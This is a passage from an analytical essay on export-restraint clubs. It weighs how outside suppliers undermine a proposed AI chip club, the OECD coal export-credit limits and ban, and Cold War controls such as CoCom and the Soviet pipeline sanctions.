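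The club could instead pay the outside supplier to stop, as the coalition in Harstad's model buys coal deposits, but other states might then build fabs in the hope of being paid too. Nordhaus adds that payments also make disputes among members more likely. For example, three countries might split a surplus of 300 equally, until two of them agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third. A different pair can then overturn that split in the same way.

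Minimum-participation clauses, which cost nothing to run, let a treaty take effect only when enough states have joined, or end it when too few remain. The first kind protects an exporter from giving up sales before its competitors do. The second can discourage a member from leaving, because its departure may end the whole agreement. Several of the locust-control agreements that Barrett describes lapse if membership falls below three, though at least one lets the last two members choose to continue. The fur seal treaty went further by allowing any party to end it for everyone, on nine months' notice, if the parties could not settle a violation.

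For example, suppose the five members that each value a withheld chip at 1 withhold one chip each, and leakage is 20%. Each member then gets 4 from the restraint (five chips at 0.8 each). If one leaves and the others carry on, it gets 3.2 from their restraint and 2 from selling its own chip, for a total of 5.2. If its exit ends the agreement, it gets only the 2 from its sale, so it stays.

The clause is weak because the other four would rather carry on. Each would get 3.2 from a club of four and only 2 if everybody sold. A member will therefore leave anyway if it expects the others to rewrite the clause afterwards. Their threat to disband becomes believable only when leakage is above 50%, because a club of four is then no longer worth having. Above 60%, even a club of five is not worth having.

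An ordinary clause also counts signatories, but a sensible clause for compute would count productive capacity. Twenty signatories that make no accelerators do nothing to reduce backfill, and one non-signatory with large fabs could make the restraint pointless. For example, the restraint might begin only when members made 90% of the world's accelerator computing power, and be reconsidered if their share fell below 75%. This would protect members from outside competition, but it would not stop outsiders from competing.

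### Chips as the reward for joining

A club that makes the best chips can offer them to states that accept its rules. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would check whether each country regulated frontier AI adequately. Parties to the agreement would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to a country that failed the check until it complied. Members earn money on every sale, so providing this reward costs them nothing.

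The obvious way to escape the rules would be to set up a "compute haven", Belfield's term for a country that attracts AI developers with light regulation, as a tax haven attracts money. He argues that chip-producing countries would have no reason to supply one. AI systems trained there without safeguards could harm the producers' own citizens, and developers there could undercut companies that had to pay for safety. The haven also couldn't rely on stockpiled chips for long, because they would fall behind new designs within a few years or even months.

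Belfield's case rests on the concentration of supply. He notes that many steps in making AI chips have one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. In 2024 he thought this concentration was unlikely to change for the foreseeable future and that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away".

The argument fails if a non-member makes chips that are good enough for the haven. Suppose a government values a year's supply of club chips at 10, but having to obey the club's rules lowers that to 7. If it could get outside chips worth 4 without those rules, it would join. If the outside chips were worth 8, it would stay out, even though the club's chips are better. Outside supply also weakens the producers' reason for refusing to supply the haven. Belfield's argument assumes that the harm they prevent by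 refusing outweighs the profit they would make by selling, but they prevent less harm once someone else will supply the haven.

Access to the club's chips could still persuade a government to join if those chips improved faster than the outsider's. The government in the example would join if the club's chips were worth 20 and the outsider's stayed at 8. This lead should matter most to a country whose companies want to compete with the best AI developers. A country that just wants enough compute for translation, medical records and surveillance may be satisfied with much less, in which case better club chips would add little to the offer.

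A buyer might also join, collect its chips and leave. Belfield discusses a component that would keep a chip working only while it received signed permission from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years to spread them widely enough. Ansari warns that manufacturing may have become less concentrated by then. Some buyers would also have a new reason to prefer an outsider's chips if the group's chips could be disabled from abroad.

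Offering access to chips as a reward for joining suits a club that wants to deny chips to particular states or attach safety conditions to their use. It conflicts with limiting the world's compute, because every country that joins becomes a customer. Under a fixed world total, new members' chips would have to come out of existing members' allowances, giving existing members a reason to keep newcomers out.

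### How other proposals treat outsiders

Belfield expects his proposed international agency to consist of US allies, without China, because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. China could in principle regain access to chips by accepting inspections. Countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import many chips but had no effective regulation of frontier AI when he wrote. They would have to change their laws or lose supplies. The plan therefore has leverage over outsiders that buy chips, but no comparable leverage over those that sell them.

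Belfield also describes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models together. Access could depend on contribution, as in the F-35 fighter programme, where partner countries belonged to different tiers. The outsiders that cause trouble for such a project might be neglected allies. Belfield notes that the Netherlands and the East Asian chipmaking countries could join British and Canadian researchers in a rival project if Washington shut them out. He considers this a distant second best for them, since the East Asian countries depend on American protection, but the possibility gives them some bargaining power over the club's terms.

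*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "Compute Pause Button" to stop training runs above a set amount of computation. Governments would combine export controls with production quotas, a worldwide chip registry and limits built into the hardware. Quotas would cover chips that a country makes and uses at home, which export controls do not. The plan therefore suits a general limit better than Belfield's does, but it depends more on every capable producer joining.

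Ansari also mentions a conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, under which the parties would verify each other's compliance. Verification can reassure members that their partners are not cheating, which should help hold a club together, but it does not lower *r*. Barrett (1998) similarly argues that treaties in general are limited by the difficulty of deterring free-riders, not of enforcing compliance. In a chip club, perfect inspections could confirm that every member had kept its promise while an outsider supplied the target.

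### What a scheduled review changes

A scheduled review can make a government more willing to join, because nobody knows how fast outside supply will grow. The member in the earlier example values each withheld chip at 3 and would earn 2 by selling it. It expects leakage of 0.2 for three years, after which leakage is equally likely to stay at 0.2 or rise to 0.6. Each year, the member gains 0.4 per chip from the restraint at the lower rate and loses 0.8 at the higher one.

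If the club demands a 12-year commitment, the member expects to gain 1.2 over the first three years and lose 1.8 over the other nine, a net loss of 0.6, so it refuses. If it may leave after a review in year three, it still expects to gain 1.2 over the first three years, and it then stays only if leakage has remained low. Those later years now add an expected 1.8, for a total expected gain of 3.0.

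Earlier theoretical work also suggested that letting members withdraw from a treaty may partly offset the incentive to free-ride, according to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020). But this flexibility harms the other members, who may have turned away customers for three years while relying on a partner that then leaves.

Reviews also let a club adapt. In Barrett's example, the members increase their cuts as soon as another country joins and reduce them when one leaves. Reviews give real governments the occasion they need to renegotiate. They can extend the restraint when a major producer joins, close a route for backfill, or stop withholding chips that outsiders now make easily. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol tightened it by agreeing to phase out 20 substances by the end of the century.

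Al Ramiah and colleagues want an expert panel to revise their computing threshold regularly because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually let more dangerous systems through. Ansari describes pressure to raise the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Developers use more computation every year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models, and Erben and colleagues have recommended raising it tenfold and reviewing it periodically. The same conflict would arise over a chip threshold, and outside supply would be another reason to change it.

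A known date also has drawbacks. A chipmaker that wants to sell can concentrate its lobbying on the months when officials must reopen the question, and a government that wants to leave can do so with less embarrassment than if it broke a standing promise. If members know that the restraint will end on that date whatever happens, they also have less incentive to comply in the final months, since defecting no longer puts future cooperation at risk. A review that may lead to renewal preserves some of that incentive.

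*Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties* (Harstad and Kessler, 2024) models politicians who want environmental policy to be strict in future but are tempted to relax it when they hold office. A treaty helps them by binding later governments. More countries sign than in a model without this temptation, especially where politics is unstable and polarised. A government might similarly join a chip restraint to bind a successor that would be keener on sales. An easy exit could weaken that commitment. If a review falls soon after an election, the successor can undo much of it.

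The review date also affects the outsider's plans. A company deciding whether to build a fab must consider that the club could return to the market after the next review and win back its customers. That risk may discourage private investors, but it probably won't discourage a government that wants to be self-sufficient, because the same review could instead tighten the restraint.

An escape clause lets a member suspend the rule temporarily, for a fee, when trouble arises between reviews. Suppose leakage is 0.2, so that withholding a chip is worth 2.4 to the member. Selling the chip normally earns it 2, but earns 3 in a year when its chipmaker is short of orders. With a fee of 0.5 a chip, the member complies in normal years and pays to sell in the bad one, when it might otherwise have left. If the fee is above 0.6, it never uses the clause, and if there is no fee, it has little reason to save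 the clause for emergencies. Lasting growth in outside supply is harder to handle this way, because at *r* = 0.6 the member would want to use the clause every year.

### When members disagree at the review

A review's outcome depends heavily on what happens if the members cannot agree. Suppose changes need everyone's consent, and four of five members want to keep the restraint while the fifth wants to sell.

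If the restraint lapses by default, the fifth member can end it by refusing to renew. It can also demand a payment or an exception in return for its vote, even if it would have stayed without one. A new government that dislikes the policy can let it lapse by doing nothing. But no member is locked in, so hesitant states should be more willing to join, and the club won't keep withholding chips for years after outsiders have made the effort useless.

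If the restraint tightens whenever a review ends without agreement, a single member that favours strict rules can block any loosening. A member that wants looser rules must then comply, leave openly or look for exceptions. This default makes the rule more likely to survive its review but makes members less likely to stay together. Exporters also know what to expect if talks fail and can start looking for other customers. Governments make a weaker commitment when they agree to review a restraint with a view to tightening it, as they did for coal export credits in 2019, but don't settle what happens if they disagree.

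The choice of goods covered by the automatic step matters as much as the default. For example, a member might withhold 100 advanced accelerators a year, with leakage of 0.2, and gain 40 from the arrangement. If the club lowers its performance threshold, the member must also withhold 100 older chips. Outsiders can make these more easily, so leakage is 0.6. The member loses 80 on the older chips, which leaves it 40 worse off than if it sold everything. It therefore leaves the club and stops withholding the advanced chips too. Automatic tightening would be safer if it applied to lithography machines or memory that outsiders cannot yet make.

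Leaving the rule unchanged by default widens the controls over time, because a fixed threshold covers more of each new generation of chips and eventually covers chips that outsiders make in quantity. A club could avoid this by tying its next step to outside supply. For example, it might stop controlling any class of chip for which leakage had passed one third, and tighten controls on the tools for making the other classes. The members would have to agree beforehand on who would estimate leakage and how, because those that wanted to sell would favour a high figure.

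## Export credits for coal power plants

Money is easier to replace than chips, so outside competition should weaken a club of lenders more than a club of chipmakers. One such club of lenders is a group of mostly rich governments that limited its export credit for coal power plants in 2015 and banned most of it in 2021. China, the largest lender for these plants, never belonged to the group.

### The OECD Arrangement

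Governments agreed the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits in 1978 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries. The current text, the OECD's *Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), lists 11 participants: Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants call it a "Gentlemen's Agreement". OECD staff administer it, but it is not a formal act of the organisation. A participant can withdraw by email with 180 days' notice. The EU has also written the terms into its own law. The fullest version for the period of the first coal limits is in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/179* (2018).

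The Arrangement covers official support for exports that the buyer pays off over two years or more, except military equipment and farm commodities. The buyer must pay at least 15% of the contract price up front. An agency may lend, guarantee or insure the other 85%, plus part of the local costs. The participants also set minimum interest rates, minimum charges for the risk of default and maximum repayment periods. They want exporters to compete on price and quality instead of on subsidised loans, and the Arrangement had this aim long before anyone used it to restrict coal.

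A lender outside the Arrangement can undercut its members by offering a longer loan. Suppose a buyer orders a plant for 1 billion dollars and borrows 850 million. The Arrangement limits repayment to 12 years for most power plants, so the buyer would repay about 71 million dollars of principal a year. If an outside lender offers 20 years, the annual repayment falls to 42.5 million, and an exporter bound by the Arrangement may lose the sale even if its plant is better.

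Participants can see some of each other's offers in advance. Under the 2018 text, a participant planning certain kinds of loan, including any for a new coal plant, had to notify the others at least ten days before committing. The others could not veto the loan, but if one of them had good reason to think the terms were too generous, it could ask for a special meeting, and the support could not take effect until the meeting ended. Participants could also agree on an exception, called a common line, for a single project, with silence counting as consent.

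A participant can respond to an outsider's offer by matching it, which means offering the buyer the same terms even where the common rules would otherwise forbid them. Under the European Commission text, the participant first makes "every reasonable effort" to check that a government is backing the rival offer, then notifies the other participants, as it would if the rival were one of them. Checking a Chinese offer may be hard because China has kept wide discretion over what it discloses about its deals, according to the University of Sussex's *Why all Export Credit Agencies need to be on board*. Business at OECD, a lobby group for companies, has asked governments to make matching "operable in practice", which suggests that exporters find it hard to use.

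It is less clear whether a participant may match an outsider's loan for a plant that the coal rules exclude. From 2017 to 2021 the wording favoured allowing it. The participants listed the excluded plants in a table of maximum repayment terms, in an annex on "financial terms and conditions", and they treated matched terms as complying with that annex. In 2021 they moved coal to a separate article headed "Prohibitions", in the Arrangement's first chapter. The current matching clause covers that chapter too, so a government could still argue that the ban does not apply when it matches an outsider's loan.

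The matching clause already referred to the first chapter in 2018, when that chapter contained no coal ban, so the reference does not show that participants meant to let matching override the ban. The clause also concerns the terms of a loan, which need not include whether an agency may lend at all, and any matching must be consistent with a participant's international obligations. The clause does not settle whether matching overrides the ban. If matching does override it, the ban would bind participants only in deals where no outside government made an offer.

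### The limits of 2015

The United States restricted its own export credits for coal plants before it asked other countries to do the same. Its export credit agency, US Exim, provided about $7 billion in support for coal mining and coal power between 2007 and 2013, including nearly $1 billion for the Sasan plant in India. In 2013 its board stopped supporting coal plants in most markets unless they captured their carbon, according to *US Exim opens door to overseas coal-fired power*, an article in the trade-finance magazine GTR. American exporters then faced rivals whose governments still lent freely, so the United States had a commercial reason as well as a climate one to seek a common rule.

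On 17 November 2015, after two years of talks, the participants agreed to the OECD's *Sector Understanding on Export Credits for Coal-Fired Electricity Generation Projects* (2015). It sorts new plants by generating unit size and efficiency. Plants that run on steam at higher pressure and temperature get more electricity from each tonne of coal, so subcritical plants are the least efficient and ultra-supercritical plants the most, with supercritical plants in between.

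| Design, or carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour | Unit above 500 MW | Unit of 300 to 500 MW | Unit below 300 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-supercritical, or under 750 g | 12 years | 12 years | 12 years |
| Supercritical, or 750 to 850 g | No support | 10 years, poorer countries only | 10 years, poorer countries only |
| Subcritical, or above 850 g | No support | No support | 10 years, poorer countries only |

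The years are maximum repayment periods, and some projects could have two more years. "Poorer countries" are those that qualify for the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest states.

The participants left several ways around the table:

- A medium or small supercritical unit could also get credit in any country where no more than 90% of people had electricity.
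- In a geographically isolated place, a plant could qualify in a richer country if cleaner alternatives were not viable. Unless the place was a physical island, all participants had to consent.
- Plants with working carbon capture fell outside the limits, and work on existing plants could get credit on the Arrangement's ordinary terms.
- The limits applied from 1 January 2017, but a project could escape them if its buyer had invited bids before that date on the basis of completed feasibility and environmental studies.

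The limits on unit size were also weaker than they appear. A poor country could not get credit for one 500 MW subcritical unit, but it could for two 250 MW units on the same site. The total could reach 600 MW if the applicant showed that one larger, more efficient unit was not viable.

David Drysdale, who headed the OECD's export credit division, estimated that more than two thirds of the coal power projects participants supported between 2003 and 2013 would have been ineligible under the rules, according to GTR's *OECD renegotiates terms for coal export credit*. This figure probably overstates how much credit the rules withheld, because a buyer with an ineligible design could order an ultra-supercritical plant instead and still borrow from the same agency for 12 years.

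### Bargaining in China's absence

In the book chapter *Negotiating in the Dragon's Shadow*, Hopewell (2020) studies the American-led attempt to prohibit export credit for coal plants. China provided nearly half of all such credit worldwide, but took no part in the talks and would not be bound by the result. Hopewell finds that exporters in the OECD were extremely reluctant to restrict their own lending while China faced no similar restriction. In her view, this undermined the attempt to reach an ambitious agreement and severely limited the effect of the one they reached.

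Liao (2021), in *The Club‐based Climate Regime and OECD Negotiations*, follows the same talks from origin to outcome and looks more closely at Japan and South Korea. She argues that China's growing influence in the market shaped what those two governments wanted, which in turn constrained what the United States could achieve. She concludes from the coal case that a "club-based" approach "proved ineffective absent China's participation", in contrast to some critics who hold that China weakens multilateral organisations by joining them.

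Both studies support the idea that an outsider can weaken a restraint even if no leakage occurs. The economic models leave this out. Members who merely expect leakage will bargain for exemptions, so the club withholds less credit from the start. If two members would have accepted a full ban had China joined, but agree only to limits on inefficient plants without it, the plants they continue to finance result from China's absence. A leakage rate would not include those plants, because the club never withheld credit for them.

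Members also had their own reasons to resist limits. Oil Change International, a campaign group, reported during the talks that Japan, Australia and South Korea were arguing for practically no limits, and that Germany was weakening the European position. A government that wants to protect its turbine makers can cite Chinese competition even if it isn't worried about it. Environmental groups made a similar complaint in *Coal finance* (2015), a briefing published a month before the agreement. Opponents of limits claimed that "dirtier" plants from countries such as China would replace those that OECD members stopped financing. The briefing called these fears unfounded, noting that China had just promised to limit finance for coal at home and abroad and that India had banned new subcritical plants.

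Neither side could prove its case in 2015. China had promised to limit finance but not to ban it, and nobody could tell from a general promise what a Chinese bank would do when a buyer came to it after a Japanese lender refused. China's share of the market made the negotiators' fear reasonable. If outside lending responds to returns as strongly as in the earlier invented loan example (an elasticity of 10, with borrowers' elasticity at 1), an outside lender with half the market would replace about 83% of a small withdrawal.

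Governments were also trying to bring China into a common system. In February 2012 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping, then China's vice-president, started the process that became the International Working Group, which aimed to write new export credit rules that would include countries outside the OECD. According to the Council of the EU's *Report on developments in the EU's export finance system* (2026), the EU and ten like-minded countries suspended the group's technical talks in November 2020. Members could not agree on whether lenders should disclose their terms or commit to international standards on borrowers' debt. In 2025 the EU again decided that conditions did not justify a high-level meeting. Negotiators therefore did not have the wider club that Liao calls for when they set the coal rules.

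### The late review

The participants had agreed in 2015 to review the coal limits by 30 June 2019, with the stated aim of strengthening them in a second phase that would begin no later than 1 January 2021. They had to consider seven matters, including climate science, the state of carbon capture, the effect of the rules on access to electricity, and the lending policies of countries outside the OECD, "especially the major exporting countries of coal-fuelled power plants".

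This was an unusually direct way to account for outsiders in a scheduled review, but the OECD text did not require any particular response to what the members found. Members could have treated more Chinese lending as a reason to relax the limits so that they could compete, or to seek China's participation before tightening them. Less Chinese lending would have made tightening easier. The participants also did not agree on what would happen if the review ended without an agreement, so the existing limits continued.

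Under the same edition of the Arrangement, the special credit terms for rail projects would lapse after 31 December 2017 unless the participants agreed otherwise, and one condition for lending in rich countries would tighten automatically on that date. The participants evidently agreed to keep the rail terms, because they did not delete them until 2023. The coal negotiators therefore had an example of a review with a default outcome, but they did not follow it.

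Both dates set for coal passed without a new rule. The OECD's *Evolution of the Arrangement on Officially Supported Export Credits* (2026), a history by OECD staff, records no change to the coal limits between their adoption and the later ban. The ban came into force on 1 November 2021, ten months after the second phase was due to begin.

### The ban and China's pledge

Pressure for the ban grew during 2021. In February, the European Commission (2021) proposed that governments immediately end export credit for coal power. In June, the leaders of the Group of Seven, which includes Japan, promised to end new direct government support for coal power abroad by the end of the year, unless the plants captured their carbon. Early in September, the EU, Canada, Norway, South Korea, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States put a joint proposal for a ban to the other participants, who met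 to discuss it on 15 and 16 September, according to EU Reporter. Japan did not sponsor the proposal, but South Korea did, although it had resisted limits in 2015.

On 21 September, five days after that meeting, Xi Jinping told the United Nations General Assembly that China would not build new coal-fired power projects abroad. His one-sentence pledge did not mention loans, plants already under contract, or plants that a Chinese company might build to power its own factory abroad.

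The participants agreed to the ban in October. According to the OECD (2021), it covers export credits and tied aid (aid that the recipient must spend in the donor country) for all new coal plants without working carbon capture. An agency may still support equipment for an existing plant if it adds carbon capture, or if it reduces pollution or carbon dioxide emissions without extending the plant's life or capacity. The ban ended the earlier exemptions for poor countries, small units and isolated places.

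The OECD ban does not cover untied official loans, which a borrower may spend on goods from any country. It also does not cover coal mines, although the participants agreed to consider "other coal related projects" at their next review. Commercial banks can still lend without an agency's guarantee. Liao and Hopewell wrote before the ban, so their conclusions apply to the partial limits of 2015 and the negotiation that produced them. Within a year of the publication of Liao's article, the participants had adopted a rule close to the one the United States first sought, without admitting China to the group.

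### Measuring backfill from China

The studies establish that China was a large lender, but this does not show how many of the refused projects it financed. For a rough estimate of what full replacement would have required after 2017, suppose that China and the participants would each have provided half of the world's export credit for coal plants, and that the projects excluded in 2015 represented two thirds of the participants' lending. The participants would then have withheld a third of the world total. To replace all of it, China would have had to lend two thirds more than it otherwise would have.

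The amount withheld was moderate for a state with large public banks. Oil Change International and two other environmental groups counted 34 billion dollars of support for coal from OECD export credit agencies between 2007 and 2014, or about 4.3 billion a year. Two thirds of that, 2.8 billion, is a generous estimate of the amount withheld, because it assumes that the excluded projects were as large as the others and that no buyer switched to an eligible design.

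The leakage rate should exclude plants whose buyers switch to a design that still qualifies for OECD credit. Suppose the rules made 20 planned plants ineligible. The buyers of eight order a more efficient design and keep their OECD credit, seven turn to Chinese lenders that would not otherwise have financed them, and five give up. The leakage rate is 58%, because Chinese lenders financed seven of the 12 plants that lost members' credit. Dividing by all 20 would give 35%, but that includes the eight plants that members still financed.

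Totals from project databases can also mislead. Devex's *US Treasury backs proposal to end coal financing* reports one count that found the three largest economies had financed 233 gigawatts of new overseas power capacity since 2005, most of it burning fossil fuels. That total combines China with two club members, the United States and Japan, and coal with other fuels. Even a series covering only Chinese coal loans could hide backfill. If those loans would otherwise have fallen by 50% but fell by only 20%, the difference could be backfill.

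A better test would follow individual plants. An analyst would list the projects that had applied to an OECD agency before the rules changed and then became ineligible, and record who eventually paid for each. Comparing them with similar projects that remained eligible would help separate the rule's effect from a general decline in coal. The ten-day notifications would not be enough for this list, because agencies had no reason to report loans they had already refused.

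If China kept its September 2021 pledge, new Chinese credit for coal plants would fall towards zero, and so would backfill. Backfill after that date would then be weak evidence of how a ban fares against an outsider that wants the business. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said in May 2025 that US Exim was the "only export credit agency in the world" open to coal power. If he was right, China's agencies had closed to it as well. His remark is an advocate's judgement, not a count of loans, and it does not cover Chinese companies that build plants with their own money.

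### Explanations for the tightening

OECD countries began moving to end export credits for coal power plants before China made its pledge in 2021. The Group of Seven made its promise three months before Xi's speech, and the seven sponsors also tabled their proposal before he spoke. But all the participants reached agreement only after the speech, when hesitant governments could no longer argue that China would take their sales. China's pledge may therefore have made the last agreements easier to reach, though this is hard for outsiders to check because the participants negotiate in private.

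Influence could also have run the other way, with China making its pledge partly because Japan and South Korea, its main rivals in the business, were already leaving. A government that expects to be the only remaining lender for coal plants has to weigh extra sales against being blamed alone for the emissions. In the models, a member's exit from a restraint encourages others to leave, and a competitor's exit from a disreputable trade might likewise encourage others to leave that trade. The dates fit this account but do not prove it.

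A third possibility is that everybody was giving up a business that was losing its value. Oil Change International wrote in 2015 that alternatives to coal were growing rapidly. In 2025 Kate DeAngelis of Friends of the Earth, another campaign group, said the "target market" for American coal finance was unclear because most countries had moved away from coal. If buyers want fewer plants, a lender gives up less by refusing to finance them, whether or not it belongs to the club.

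Cheaper renewables and weaker demand can't fully explain why governments agreed to stop backing coal plants. Japan and South Korea continued to back plants in countries such as Vietnam until 2021, according to GTR, so some demand remained when they agreed to stop. But these trends could still have reduced the number of future projects that each government expected to lose.

The club's later attempt to restrict export credits for oil and gas is a useful comparison because the members and the institution were the same. The participants had agreed to review the coal article by the end of 2022 but again started late, in March 2023. The EU wanted to extend the ban to other fossil fuels. Climate Home News' *Bid to end export credit help for oil and gas fails* describes notes by South Korea's export credit insurer on the talks in March and June 2024. By its account, South Korea, Australia and Türkiye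 opposed the proposals, while the United States, Japan and Switzerland were "reserved". The Biden administration reportedly came to support restrictions late in 2024, but South Korea and Türkiye still objected and there was no deal, according to GTR's *Trump directs US Exim to return to coal financing*.

The same club tightened its rule on coal but could not do so on oil and gas. If regular reviews were enough to produce stricter limits, the attempt on oil and gas should have had a better chance. The contrast fits the view that governments restrain exports they no longer value much, since oil and gas projects still offered plenty of business. It also fits the view that China's pledge mattered, since that pledge covered only coal. The contrast can't separate these explanations, but it weakens the idea that the club itself caused the change. On the available evidence, the Arrangement probably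 turned a shift in national policies into a common rule, and China's pledge probably reduced what members would lose by adopting it.

### Defection and competition after the ban

The United States has since tested the rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies including US Exim to remove policies that discouraged finance for coal. The bank's board voted unanimously to do so on 1 May, according to Reuters' *US Ex-Im Bank votes to reverse ban on overseas coal lending* (2025). The vote ended the bank's 2013 restrictions but not the 2021 ban, and the United States was still a participant in January 2026.

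Removing a domestic restriction does not in itself breach the Arrangement. US Exim would breach it by supporting a new coal plant without carbon capture, unless matching or another exception applied. GTR named no such loan when it reported the vote. A member can therefore prepare to defect without giving the 180 days' notice. The other participants could object to a loan and call for consultations, but they could not impose a fine, because the Arrangement is a gentlemen's agreement. Weak demand may be a better safeguard, since the bank will have few chances to break the rule if few buyers want American-financed coal plants.

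The participants have meanwhile eased the terms on much of their other lending. In July 2023 they raised the standard maximum repayment period to 15 years, from 8.5 years for rich OECD countries and 10 for others. The Council of the EU wants further "flexibility" so that exporters can compete with lenders outside the OECD, whose support it says continues to distort competition in developing countries. It also complains that the participants are making more use of untied loans and similar instruments outside the common terms. Outside competition has helped persuade members to relax their rules for other lending, but it did not break the ban on coal, the one sector where the largest competitor had also promised to stop.

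### From power plants to data centres

A group of lenders seeking to restrain AI compute could copy many of these rules. Members could notify each other before backing a large data centre, set a threshold in total processing performance instead of megawatts, and review it on a fixed date. Judging by the coal case, they should settle two questions at the start: whether a member may match an outsider's loan for an excluded project, and what happens if a review ends without agreement. Coal lenders could leave both unclear because their business was shrinking, but lenders to data centres would be in a growing business.

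Under the 2015 coal limits, members also had to give up their least advanced exports. Agencies could still finance ultra-supercritical plants of any size in any country, so a manufacturer with the best technology might even gain if the limits pushed buyers towards it. A limit on frontier compute would instead cover the most powerful chips, where American companies and their suppliers have the fewest rivals and the most to sell, and leave older chips to open competition. Members would therefore probably resist it harder than they resisted the coal limits.

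Buyers who were refused credit for a coal plant could often get official credit on good terms for wind, solar or gas instead. Companies that train frontier models have poorer substitutes, so if they were refused credit, they would probably be more willing than coal buyers to pay an outside lender's price.

An outside lender to AI projects may be unable to supply the chips. Export credit normally pays for goods from the lender's own country. When a Chinese agency financed a coal plant, Chinese companies could build it, so the buyer could get both the loan and the equipment from China. To finance a data centre in the same way, a Chinese agency would need enough Chinese AI chips to equip it. A Gulf fund could pay for American chips, but only while the exporting group still sold them abroad.

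A coal plant also stays where it is built, and inspectors can check its design and size for decades. The owner of a data centre can rent its chips to a customer abroad or move them to another building after the loan is made. A compute rule would therefore need conditions on use that last as long as the loan, which coal lenders hardly needed.

The greatest difference between coal and compute may be timing. The coal club took nearly six years to move from partial limits to a ban, and its 2015 agreement took effect more than 13 months after it was reached. Power plants run for decades, so a late ban can still prevent most of the emissions from plants not yet built. Six years covers several generations of accelerators. A compute club that moved at the same pace could spend its whole first phase restricting chips that outsiders had learned to make. Buyers could also use the 13 months' notice to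 order as many chips as they could.

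## The record of older export-control groups

When governments banned export credit for coal plants, they gave up a business that was already shrinking. Since 1950, Western governments have formed groups to restrict exports of machine tools, computers, nuclear reactors and missiles, all of which their companies could easily sell. These groups have faced competition from capable suppliers outside the group, and some have lasted for decades.

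### CoCom and its members

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) coordinated Western embargoes on the Soviet bloc and China from 1950 to 1994. In the 1980s its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) puts its permanent staff at about a dozen and its budget at roughly 500,000 dollars a year. Members kept secret lists of nuclear, military and "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses). A member needed the consent of all the others to sell the most sensitive of these to a communist country. But CoCom had no treaty and no penalties, and each government decided for itself whether to bring a sale to the committee.

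The embargo cost some members more than others. Trade with the East made up 1.7% of American exports but 2 to 6% of the larger European countries' trade. The United States also controlled more goods than its partners did. Only 124 of the 214 categories on its list matched CoCom's, so its allies were effectively outsiders for the other 90. Neutral Sweden, Austria and Switzerland sold the Soviet bloc some listed goods of their own and were also routes for diversion.

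Under CoCom, a company that followed the rules could lose a sale while the Soviet Union got similar goods from another member country. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused because the presses might help Soviet aircraft makers. It changed its mind on learning that France could supply similar ones, and asked CoCom for an exception. France had already sold its presses without consulting the committee and would not admit it, so CoCom rejected the American request and Cyril Bath lost the sale.

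### The Soviet gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe, with deliveries due to start in 1984. After Poland's government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan suspended American licences for oil and gas equipment. CoCom had not agreed to this ban. Its European members wanted the gas, and their engineering companies needed the orders.

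*Soviet Gas Pipeline* (Hardt and Gold, 1982) reports that the ban mainly affected two kinds of equipment. Caterpillar could no longer sell pipelaying machines, and General Electric could not deliver 175 million dollars' worth of rotors and other parts for the compressors that push gas along the pipe. Komatsu of Japan made pipelayers similar to Caterpillar's and had contracts to supply 900 of them. Japan's Export-Import Bank let it complete its sale in February 1982. Komatsu may have won some of those orders before the ban, so the 900 machines may not all have been replacements for Caterpillar's.

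The rotors were harder to replace, since all the European compressor makers relied on General Electric's patents. But General Electric had licensed a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, to make them. West Germany had promised not to undermine the American sanctions, but its economics minister told the cabinet that the promise covered only new contracts and those with an American main contractor, which left out the German compressor order.

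Officials in Washington disagreed about how to close this gap. In February 1982 the State Department opposed extending the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees while it was still asking allies to adopt similar measures, according to *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982), a paper in the CIA's archive. Reagan extended the ban to both on 18 June, saying he aimed to advance "reconciliation in Poland" (*Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions*, 1982).

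Four allied governments then openly resisted Reagan. France and Britain ordered companies to honour their Soviet contracts, and Italy and West Germany said their companies would too. In August a French freighter left Le Havre with three compressors, and the United States barred the two companies responsible from receiving any American goods. Within weeks senior officials persuaded Reagan to limit such penalties to oil and gas equipment. British, Italian and German companies shipped turbines and compressors anyway.

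Allied governments also backed the finance. In July, less than a month after Reagan extended the ban, German banks agreed to lend the Soviet Union 1.13 billion dollars, enough to cover 85% of its orders for German equipment. The loan had a German state guarantee and an interest rate of 7.8%. Hardt and Gold explain that in an earlier version of the deal, the Soviet Union accepted an inflated price for the compressors in return for that low rate, which brought the true rate to about 9.6%. Because exporters can shift money between the price and the interest rate, a common minimum rate is hard to enforce.

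The Reagan administration expected the wider ban to delay the pipeline by up to two years. Edward Hewett, an economist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress that a significant delay was unlikely. The Soviet Union could combine the available European turbines with its own 25-megawatt and older 10-megawatt models, although it would have to redesign some compressor stations. The pipeline began delivering gas to Western Europe in 1984, as planned, so Hewett's forecast seems to have been more accurate. The sanctions did slow a separate Soviet-Japanese oil and gas project off Sakhalin, by at least a year according to the Japanese announcement.

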